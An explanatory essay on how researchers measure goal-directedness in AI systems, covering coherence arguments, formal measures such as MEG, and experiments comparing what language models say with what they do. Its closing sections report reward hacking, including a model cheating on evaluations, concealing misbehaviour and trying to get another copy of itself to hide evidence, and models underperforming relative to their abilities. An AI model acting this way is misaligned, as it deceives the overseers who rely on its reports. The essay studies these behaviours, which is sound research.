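Here *h* is everything that has happened so far and *a* is an action. If we count each day's work as one action, the machine that makes paperclips on Monday and cakes on Tuesday scores 2, and any other plan scores less. Each thing it does is therefore the best means to this goal. The same would be true if it had spent Tuesday dropping cakes on the floor.

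In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah uses this recipe, which others had noticed before him, to answer an argument about very capable AI. According to that argument, if an agent violates expected utility theory, some other strategy would never do worse than the agent's own and would do better in at least one situation. People could not find such mistakes in a system much cleverer than they are, so it would look to them as if it maximised expected utility. Many people think such a system would be dangerous.

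Shah replies that everything looks like an expected utility maximiser. His best-known example is a robot that constantly twitches. By the recipe, the robot maximises its expected utility perfectly, but it isn't pursuing a goal in any ordinary sense. Making it more intelligent needn't change this, because it could make very accurate predictions about the world that never affect what it does. Shah agrees that nobody would build such a robot. But then our reason for expecting AI systems to have goals is what people choose to build, and we can't infer that a system will have goals from its intelligence alone.

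He also considers defining an agent's preferences by what it would choose if it had plenty of time to think. He objects that we could apply this definition to a thermostat or a rock. The reflective test doesn't have quite this problem, since it requires an agent that can form beliefs. But if a twitching robot could reflect and had the goal in the recipe, it would correctly conclude that twitching was the best means to it.

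### Pressure towards coherence

Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that any behaviour could be coherent, but objects that we want to know what is likely, not just what is possible. She also points out that coherence depends on an agent's actual preferences and beliefs, so we can't establish it just by finding some goal that fits the agent's behaviour.

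Suppose an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then switches to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 for less than he originally had for $5. The program might have wanted this sequence of purchases. But if it wants its user to have money and a good membership, and weighs them differently each time, it has a reason to change. Its makers also have a reason to change it, and it might lose its users to a more consistent program.

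Grace expects such changes to make behaviour more goal-directed on average. If a creature values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones, it will probably settle on a figure such as twelve. It is much less likely to start wanting one particular sequence of red and blue balls. The changed creature would resemble the original but waste less. Similarly, a twitching creature with ordinary preferences and some ability to notice conflicts among them would probably stop twitching.

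Grace doesn't know how strong this pressure is, and notes that it hasn't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. It also doesn't obviously apply to a system that has no preferences beyond a tendency to behave in certain ways. Her reply is compatible with Shah's argument, as she partly recognises. Shah is right that competence doesn't logically imply having goals, but the two may well tend to go together, as Grace suggests.

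We can't use her reply to find out what a system wants, because it relies on preferences that we can't see from outside. But it does suggest that some goals are more plausible than others before we observe anything. An AI system is more likely to have started out caring about money, points or clicks than about an exact history of twitches.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this suggestion into a calculation. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we treat something as having beliefs and desires when doing so helps us predict it. We can predict a falling stone more easily from the laws of motion than from a desire to reach the ground, but with a program that plays the board game Go, supposing that it wants to win helps us more than studying its millions of numerical settings.

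Their method compares two kinds of hypothesis. A "device" follows a rule that specifies its output for each input, while an "agent" pursues a goal and usually, though not always, chooses one of the best actions for it. If the two kinds are equally likely at the start, then

*P*(agent | behaviour) = *G* / (*G* + *D*).

*G* is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all candidate goals, and *D* is its probability averaged over all candidate rules.

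They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, *G* was about 0.000012 and *D* about 0.000000013, so the odds were roughly 940 to 1 that it was an agent. It also counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to 1 that it was a device.

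In one path, which resembled the change from paperclips to cakes, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned round and went to the green one. The triangle was better described as a device if agents had to keep a single goal throughout, but it was clearly an agent if they could occasionally change goals. The calculation could distinguish a change of goal from aimless movement only after Orseau and colleagues had assumed that such changes were possible and fairly rare.

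The result depends even more on the list of goals. The triangle counted as a device when it followed the walls, though we might be tempted to say it wanted to avoid them. The only goals on the list were the four balloons, so the calculation couldn't test for a goal of avoiding walls or for the goal in Shah's recipe.

Orseau and colleagues also discuss allowing every goal that a computer could represent, and giving shorter descriptions a higher initial probability. This seems a sensible way to deal with the recipe. To describe the recipe's goal, we have to state the rule the robot follows and add that the robot gets 1 for following it, so calling the robot an agent makes the description longer. But they warn that the non-agent description can lose this advantage if the calculation also penalises rules that take a long time to compute. The calculation wouldn't penalise the time agents spend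 planning, so everything might then look like an agent. They propose doubling the penalty on the length of goals to compensate. This is reasonable, but they make the adjustment because they already think that some things shouldn't count as agents.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues also build on Dennett's idea, but they measure how much a goal helps us predict behaviour. They call this maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is.

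To calculate MEG for a known goal, we first consider every average utility that a system could achieve, from the worst to the best. For each, we find the most unpredictable way of behaving that would achieve it. This gives us a set of models that assume nothing about the system except its goal and how well it pursues it. We then choose the model that best predicts what the system does and compare it with guessing at random. For a single choice,

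MEG = the maximum, over these models, of the average of [ln *m*(*d* | *s*) − ln(1/*n*)],

where *m*(*d* | *s*) is the probability the model gives to choice *d* in situation *s*, and *n* is the number of options. The average is over what the system actually does. If there are several choices, we add up their contributions.

Suppose a system has two options and takes the one that serves its goal 90 per cent of the time. Let success be worth 1 and failure 0. The models then give the goal-serving option a probability of

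*e*^β / (*e*^β + 1),

where β is how strongly the model favours success. The best model also gives this option a probability of 0.9, which makes β equal to ln 9, or about 2.2. So

MEG = 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 + ln 2 ≈ −0.325 + 0.693 ≈ 0.37.

The unit is the nat, a measure of information based on natural logarithms. A system that always took the goal-serving option would score ln 2, or about 0.69, and one that tossed a coin would score 0. Making success worth 100 wouldn't change these scores, because the best β would be a hundred times smaller. A system that took the goal-serving option only 10 per cent of the time would also score 0.37, since it would be avoiding the goal just as reliably. MacDermott and colleagues mention that we could give such scores a minus sign.

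A system scores 0 for any goal it can't affect. Ada's humming therefore rightly scores 0 when a timer will open the safe anyway.

### When the goal is unknown

If we don't know the goal, we can calculate MEG for each goal in some class and take the highest score. We can also name some feature of the world and consider every goal that depends only on that feature. For a mouse that may or may not reach some cheese, we need to consider only three goals: getting the cheese, avoiding it, and being indifferent.

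Suppose that moving the bolt is the only way dialling can affect whether the safe is open. A result proved by MacDermott and colleagues then implies that Ada must score at least as highly for goals about the bolt as for goals about the safe. So we can't tell from a high score whether she wants the bolt back for its own sake or only to get the door open.

Both versions of MEG were tested in a simulated world of 40 squares, where an agent has to reach a corner without being blown over a cliff. In the first test, the agent acted increasingly at random. When it departed from the best action with probability 0.1, it scored 2.4 for the goal it was designed to pursue and about 26 for the best goal a computer search found. Both scores fell almost to 0 as its behaviour became more random. The gap between 2.4 and 26 shows that the goal that best predicts a system's behaviour may be quite different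 from the one its designers gave it.

They then made the task easier by enlarging the target from one square to four, and used an agent that always acted in the best way:

| Squares in the target | Score for the designed goal | Score for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Success at an easier task is weaker evidence that an agent is aiming at it, so the score for the designed goal mostly falls as the task gets easier, though it rises slightly at the end. The score in the last column stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest target squares, as if it cared only about those. If the search can represent the designed goal, the best goal it finds should score at least as highly. With one square, the search stopped at 34.3, which shows a weakness in the search. MacDermott and colleagues say that this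 method gives only a lower bound.

### Scoring the twitching robot

Suppose that Shah's robot has one arm and swings it ten times: left, right, left, right and so on. It has two options each time, so the maximum score is 10 × ln 2, or about 6.93. Its actual score depends on which goals we allow:

| What the robot's goal may depend on | MEG |
|---|---|
| Which way it swings at each step | 6.93 |
| Where the robot is in the room | 0 |
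| Where its arm ends up, valued the same way at every step | 0 |
| Where its arm ends up at each step | 6.93 |

If goals may depend on the robot's own actions, the recipe gives it the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that this is true of every system that behaves in a fixed way. They say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would therefore not be very informative. They avoid the trivial result by considering only goals about states of the world.

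This works if twitching doesn't change the relevant states, just as it doesn't change where the robot is in the room. It also works if the value the robot places on each arm position must stay the same over time. A robot that preferred having its arm on the left would keep swinging it left, so this goal predicts the alternating swings no better than a coin toss.

But the arm's position at each step is also a state of the world, and together these positions show exactly what the robot did. If goals can depend on them, we can restate the trivial goal in terms of them. Requiring an end that we can specify apart from the means fails for the same reason.

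We could exclude these goals too, but that would exclude some sensible ones. If someone built the robot to conduct an orchestra, the position of its arm at each beat would be what mattered. MacDermott and colleagues mention penalising complicated goals instead. That would help with a long, irregular series of twitches, but not with "left, right, left, right", which is a very simple pattern. If the twitching robot and the conductor move their arms in the same way, and we look only at their arms, no restriction can exclude one and keep the other.

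### Counting the goals that an act would serve

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, take a different approach. Instead of asking whether some goal fits the behaviour, they ask how many goals would favour it. They define a system's goal-directedness as

*G* = *P*(behaviour | pursuing a random goal) / *P*(behaviour | acting at random).

Walking through a door that leads to many rooms will often score above 1, because the best things for many different goals lie beyond it. The twitching robot scores exactly 1, which means the recipe gives it no advantage. It can twitch in 2¹⁰ (1,024) different sequences, and no twitch affects what it can do next. If we assign values to its twitches at random, each sequence is equally likely to be the best, so the probability is 1 in 1,024 in both cases.

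Xu and Rivera also want to avoid convoluted goals, so in another version they draw goals that reward only a few states or moves. They couldn't count every goal directly, so they trained classifiers to tell goal-pursuing behaviour from random behaviour. In 10,000 small artificial worlds, the best clue was whether a system stayed where it was. Systems pursuing goals did this less often. However, the classifiers were poor at distinguishing systems with few rewards from those with many.

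They then tried a similar method on Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They trained copies on mathematical problems, with each copy learning from one, ten or all of the tokens (words or parts of words) in each text. A classifier that read the copies' internal activity could rank them by how many tokens they had learned from, even after training on different problems. This shows how the copies had learned, but to infer that those which learned from fewer tokens were more goal-directed, we have to accept an analogy between learning from few tokens and pursuing a goal with few rewards.

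The conductor also scores 1, because moving its arm doesn't open up further possibilities. The measure is better at detecting behaviour useful for many goals than at detecting a specialised goal.

### Is there a fact to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of this kind can be objective. In their view, such a measure reflects how well a system fits the model someone has chosen for it.

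Rajcic and Søgaard also object that if there is no cheese in the maze, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so a wandering mouse counts as pursuing it. Likewise, if a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes, every path is equally good for reaching the black hole. MEG gives 0 in both cases, since the mouse's choices make no difference. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest score available in these cases, so every way of behaving is equally goal-directed. This reply seems weak, because a score of 0 means only that the behaviour provides no evidence of the goal.

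They are more persuasive about how precisely to describe a goal. A mouse that always runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, any food, or even something yellow. All these goals can predict the same path, and a calculation can compare only those that someone has thought to include.

The presence of other agents also makes it harder to infer goals from behaviour. If two mice are competing for the cheese, one may move away from it to mislead the other. To recognise this as a bluff, we have to model what each mouse thinks the other will do, and the number of possibilities quickly becomes unmanageable.

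Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that we can find goals by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 simple classifiers, each on one of two tasks, then tried to tell from the numerical weights which task each had learned, and did no better than chance. This is limited evidence, since they acknowledge that a better method of reading the weights might have worked. Xu and Rivera had also read activity rather than weights.

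They still accept that measures can be useful in suitable settings if people state the assumptions openly, and they recommend studying goal-directed behaviour in simulations of many interacting agents. *The Veto Variable* (2026) answers the general worry similarly, saying that a measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to the candidate goals. That is a good reply to the charge that talk of goals is hopelessly vague, but it concedes that somebody has to choose the candidates.

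### Looking inside and changing the circumstances

Newer work tries to get more evidence. For example, *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test that Chiappetta and Mahari proposed the same year. Among other things, the test assesses whether a system keeps a stable goal when its instructions are ambiguous or someone tries to redirect it. Stability is useful evidence of a goal but not proof, since a robot that twitched regardless of its instructions would also be very hard to redirect.

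Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined behavioural evidence with evidence from inside the system. They told OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B to reach a certain square in a maze. When it needed a key to open a door on the way, it always succeeded. When they removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Someone who saw only those moves might conclude that its goal was to collect keys.

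Arghal and colleagues could also use the model's internal activity to recover a rough map of where the model and the target were, and the model's moves broadly fitted this map. This helps because we can infer an agent's goal from its behaviour only if we know what it believes. An observer who knows that the code is 9012 would see little sign that Ada wants the safe open when she dials 5678. But the researchers had told the model its goal, so they didn't have to choose among all the goals it might have had.

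Each of these measures needs some assumption about which goals are sensible in order to exclude trivial ones. Orseau and colleagues choose a list of goals or a way of measuring simplicity, and MacDermott and colleagues choose which features of the world to consider. Xu and Rivera seem to come closest to treating all goals alike, but they first decide which situations count as the same. If we treated every history as a separate situation and gave each move a random value, every way of behaving would be equally likely to be the best, so all behaviour, including the walk through the door, would score 1.

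Such assumptions can be modest, and we can test the goals they favour by changing the circumstances. Suppose somebody destroys the machine's paperclips on Tuesday, while it is baking cakes. If its goal was to make ten of each, it should make more paperclips. If its goal changed overnight from paperclips to cakes, it should go on baking. The goal of doing whatever it does is compatible with both responses, so we learn nothing by attributing that goal to the machine.

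## Comparing what AI systems say about their means with what they do

A language model, unlike the machine that makes paperclips, can answer questions. Researchers can therefore try the reflective test on it much as Ada's friend would try it on her, by telling it to stop and think:

1. Give the model a goal and a set of possible actions.
2. Record what it does.
3. Ask it, after some reasoning, which action would best serve the goal.
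4. Compare its answer with what it did.

Researchers also have to decide which beliefs the reflection starts from, how it may change those beliefs, and when it ends, as they would when judging a person.

Once Ada's friend has questioned her, she remembers 5678, and he can't find out what she would have dialled if he had kept quiet. With a model, researchers can avoid this problem by questioning one copy and letting another act without seeing the question. This would work even in a case like Ben's, where the agent wants to order without deliberating, because one copy could study the menu while the other pointed at a dish.

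A mismatch is harder to interpret. Suppose a model has to book the cheapest flight. It answers that the best way is to compare several airlines, but it books the first flight it finds. It may have planned badly, for example by losing track of the prices. Its answer may be an unreliable report of how it chooses, merely repeating standard travel advice. Or it may have had a different goal, such as finishing quickly, which booking the first flight served well.

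### Working out the right button and pressing another

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, found a large mismatch between what Google's language model Gemma 2 27B said and what it did in a simple game. The model has 50 presses to collect as much reward as possible from several coloured buttons, each of which gives random rewards around its own fixed average. It must balance pressing the button with the best rewards so far against trying others that might be better.

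A standard method, the upper confidence bound algorithm, gives each button a score and presses the one with the highest:

score = average reward so far + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

Here *t* is the total number of presses and *n* is the number of times the player has pressed that button. The second term is large for a button with few presses and infinite for an untried one, so the algorithm tries every button early on. Schmied and colleagues told Gemma to write down the algorithm, work out the scores and act on them.

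Over 64 games, Gemma's scores ranked the right button first on 87 per cent of turns. On those turns, it pressed that button only 21 per cent of the time. More often, 58 per cent of the time, it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried, though the paper's introduction gives this figure as 64 per cent.

In one answer they reproduce, Gemma had pressed blue four times and green seven times, and had never tried the others. It gave blue a score of 1.17, green a score of 1.47 and each of the others a score of infinity. Then it wrote that green had the highest score, and pressed green.

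Gemma's action matched its conclusion. Its mistake came earlier, between the scores and the conclusion, although Schmied and colleagues treat this as knowing what to do and failing to do it. If someone had asked Gemma which button to press, it would presumably have answered "green" and passed the test. The verdict therefore depends on which part of the model's text we take as its considered view.

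A different goal, such as collecting rewards, could also explain some of the mismatch. Pressing the button with the best results so far breaks the instruction to follow the algorithm, but it isn't a bad way to collect rewards in a short game. In a separate comparison with 20 buttons, the larger Gemma models did better than the algorithm over 50 presses, which Schmied and colleagues attribute to the small number of presses.

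*PaperGuide* (2026), a paper on training small models to read research papers, includes a version of the experiment with three options. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct reasoned correctly on 13.7 per cent of turns and chose correctly on 41.6 per cent of those. The new model, PaperGuide-7B, reasoned correctly on 16.5 per cent and chose correctly on 50.3 per cent of those. These results are less informative about a gap between knowing and doing, because both models rarely reasoned correctly and a random choice among three options would be right a third of the time.

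The October 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* still lists the gap among the problems of language models. Its remedy is to have the model write the algorithm as a program for a computer to run. Where this works, the model had probably been executing the algorithm poorly, since it chooses the same method either way.

### Doing less than it could

A model that performs badly may lack the ability or may not use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. Unlike MEG, their measure compares a system's results with the results it could have achieved:

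goal-directedness = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*\* − *R*₀)

*R* is the system's average result, *R*₀ is the average result of acting at random, and *R*\* is the average result it would achieve by making full use of its abilities. If random choices produce a tower of 15 cm, the model builds one of 16.5 cm, and full use of its abilities would produce one of 18 cm, the model scores 0.5. A clumsy model can still score 1 if it makes full use of the abilities it has.

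They estimated *R*\* by testing each ability separately. In one task, the model had three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height. If one block is 8 cm high and another 9 cm, a single measurement of each will make the shorter one look taller about one time in five. Averaging nine measurements of each reduces this to less than one time in a hundred.

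Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025. All eight measured each block fewer times when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Most scored clearly below 1 on the tower task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close.

Gemini 1.5 Pro showed an especially clear mismatch between what it said and what it did when it had to build two towers of roughly equal height from five blocks. It measured each block once, and three of the readings were impossible because no block could be taller than 10 cm. It wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it built the towers without doing so, and they were a poor pair.

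Even so, measuring each block once passes the reflective test in its original form, because the model would agree that one measurement is better than none. It would fail only if the test required the best available means.

A competing goal seems more likely than poor planning to be the main explanation, because the models' written reasoning nearly always contained the right approach. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which would give the models a reason to stop measuring. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, though not to the level it was capable of, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

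Rajcic and Søgaard grant that taking ability into account could in theory help with some of their puzzle cases, such as the stone that supposedly craves cheese. Since a stone can't move, it does no better by trying its best than by acting at random, so *R*\* equals *R*₀ and the formula is undefined. That seems better than calling the stone perfectly devoted to cheese.

### Valuing a situation for what it leads to

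These experiments assume that a model can value one thing as a means to another. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this by asking models to choose between pairs of described situations and fitting utilities to their choices.

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations and two possible outcomes. For example, a student who revises might have a 70 per cent chance of passing an exam, and one who doesn't a 20 per cent chance. If passing is worth 1 and failing 0, and revising matters only as a means, then revising should be worth 0.7 and not revising 0.2. The researchers measured how far each model's utilities departed from the best-fitting pattern of this kind. The departures were much smaller in more capable models.

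They also replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones, and the pattern no longer fitted. This check matters because a pattern that fitted any probabilities would be as uninformative as the goal that makes a twitching robot look perfect.

But the models only stated preferences. A model trained on a lot of human writing may have learned that people prefer revising to not revising, yet be no more likely to revise when it has a job to do. Mazeika and colleagues came a little closer to testing action by asking open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This still compares one kind of answer with another, and the two differed in many cases.

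### Acting before and after reasoning

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) came closer to testing how reflection affects action. The researchers put GPT-OSS-20B in a maze with a key and a locked door, much as Arghal and colleagues had done. At each step, they made it choose a move before reasoning and compared that move with the one it made after reasoning.

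They estimated the model's beliefs about its situation from its internal activity, and the value it placed on each situation from its moves. From these they calculated a "belief-action gap":

gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the move it made

The model's own estimated beliefs and values determine both terms. Suppose it assigns a probability of 80 per cent to being in a square where going left is worth 1 and going right is worth 0, and 20 per cent to being in a square where these values are reversed. Going left has an expected value of 0.8 and going right has an expected value of 0.2, so going right leaves a gap of 0.6. Going left leaves no gap, even if the model is wrong about which square it is in. Ada would likewise have no gap if she remembered 5678 and dialled it.

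Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it. We would expect this if reflection made the model's actions fit its beliefs better, but the measurement is unreliable. In new cases, the estimated values predicted only 29 per cent of the model's moves before reasoning and 45 per cent after it, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing among four moves. The estimated beliefs also became vaguer after reasoning. That could shrink the gap by itself, since a system that is unsure where it is has less reason to prefer one move to another.

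Okcu and colleagues also questioned the model directly. They describe three cases in which it correctly reported that a wall blocked a certain direction, yet chose to move in that direction. It is hard to think of a sensible goal that walking into a wall would serve. They questioned a separate copy of the model in a separate run, which kept the question from affecting the action. But a question about the wall draws attention to it, so it may prompt a thought that the acting copy never had, just as "Didn't you change the code?" would prompt Ada more than "Stop and think" would.

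Looking inside the model avoids leading questions, but the results can be hard to interpret. According to *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a classifier trained on the internal activity of Qwen 2.5 7B, given one hazardous medical case and one harmless one, would rank the hazardous case higher 98.2 per cent of the time. The model's written answers detected only 45.1 per cent of the hazards. The paper subtracts one figure from the other and calls the result a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does, but the two percentages measure different things. It is also doubtful that the model "knows" whatever a classifier can extract from it, just as a patient may not believe she is ill even though a doctor can find an illness in her blood.

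### Whether the stated reasoning produced the act

Models answer general questions about their own behaviour poorly. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave 25 models a questionnaire about habits such as refusing too often or adding needless warnings, and had 151 people rate 2,500 samples of the models' actual behaviour. The average correlation between the models' answers and the ratings was 0.09, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Models described their own wordiness better, with a correlation of 0.40.

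Language models can't safely replace human judges here. On responsiveness, one of the five traits, the questionnaire answers agreed much better with ratings by language models (0.53) than with ratings by people (0.18). The answers and the models' ratings may reflect the same assumptions about how language models behave, which differ from what people see.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports that self-descriptions and behavior are also inconsistently related within individual models. For several traits, a model that agreed more strongly with a statement about itself tended to act on it less.

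The reflective test depends on a more specific judgment about which means would work in the case at hand. A man may be bad at judging how patient he is and still know that he should measure a shelf before cutting it. So these results give more reason to distrust a model's description of its character than to distrust its answers about means.

An AI system's reasoning before it acts is often better evidence. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, gave models clues and checked whether their written reasoning revealed that they had used them. When a model couldn't have used a clue without reasoning in writing, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect this. The more reasoning an action requires, the harder it is for the model to leave out its real reasons.

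For simpler choices, a model can settle on a decision before its written reasoning states it. Okcu and colleagues stopped GPT-OSS-20B at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move immediately. Its choice typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, they could also identify where the model stated a choice in its reasoning. In all but one of these, the choice had settled before that point, usually by several hundred tokens (words or parts of words).

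The reasoning before the announcement still seems to have helped produce the model's choice, which the announcement mostly recorded. The model changed its preferred move six times on average before settling. When the researchers gave it reasoning from a different decision, its choice tended to follow that reasoning.

A tester should therefore trust reasoning that an action depended on more than an explanation the model gives afterwards. Hard decisions make the test difficult to apply to people, but they may make it easier to apply to language models, because the models may write out more of the relevant thinking.

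### Scoring well without doing the task

Reward hacking, the trivial means that AI developers encounter most often, is scoring well on the measure of a task without doing what the task was meant to achieve. For example, a model that has to write a working program might write one that is extremely effective as a means to passing the tests but does nothing else.

METR described many such cases in a June 2025 post on reward hacking. When METR asked models whether what they had done fitted the user's intentions, they tended to acknowledge that it didn't. So misunderstanding the request can't fully explain their behaviour.

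In June 2026, the problem was large enough to spoil METR's (2026) attempt to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating if a model improves its result by exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden methods. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, the model obtained the details of the expected answer instead of working it out.

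The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores these runs:

| How METR treats cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those runs out | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. It normally counts cheating as failure, and Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that this would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review didn't alter its conclusions.

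Whether the model looks competent in these runs depends on which end we attribute to it. If its end was to complete the tasks as their designers intended, cheating was not a means to that end, and 11.3 hours is the relevant figure. If its end was a high score, many of those failures were successes, and the model was more than twenty times as capable. The result of the reflective test also depends on the end we choose. If asked how to get a high score, the model could correctly name the method it used.

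The middle figure is meant to measure how well the model does when it works as intended. But excluding the runs that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The model might have been able to do some of them without cheating, or it might have cheated because it couldn't.

Someone who wants working software should count cheating as failure, since a program that only satisfies its tests is useless to them. But this doesn't show what end the model was pursuing. The admissions that METR obtained in 2025 don't show it either, because a model can accurately report what a user wants without sharing that end. To apply the reflective test, we would have to ask the model about its own end, which is what is in doubt.

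Its answer might also be dishonest. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed misbehaviour, and that OpenAI had found it trying to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR is somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR would worry more if later models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

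Testers could get evidence that doesn't rely on the model's own account by changing its circumstances. They could give it tasks that it can easily do honestly but that have a faulty scoring system. A model whose only goal is a high score should exploit the fault whenever that is easier than doing the work. A model whose goal is to complete the task should not exploit it, and one that cheats only as a last resort should do so mainly on tasks it can't otherwise finish. Testers would also have to vary the instructions, because METR thinks their exact wording affects how often a model cheats.
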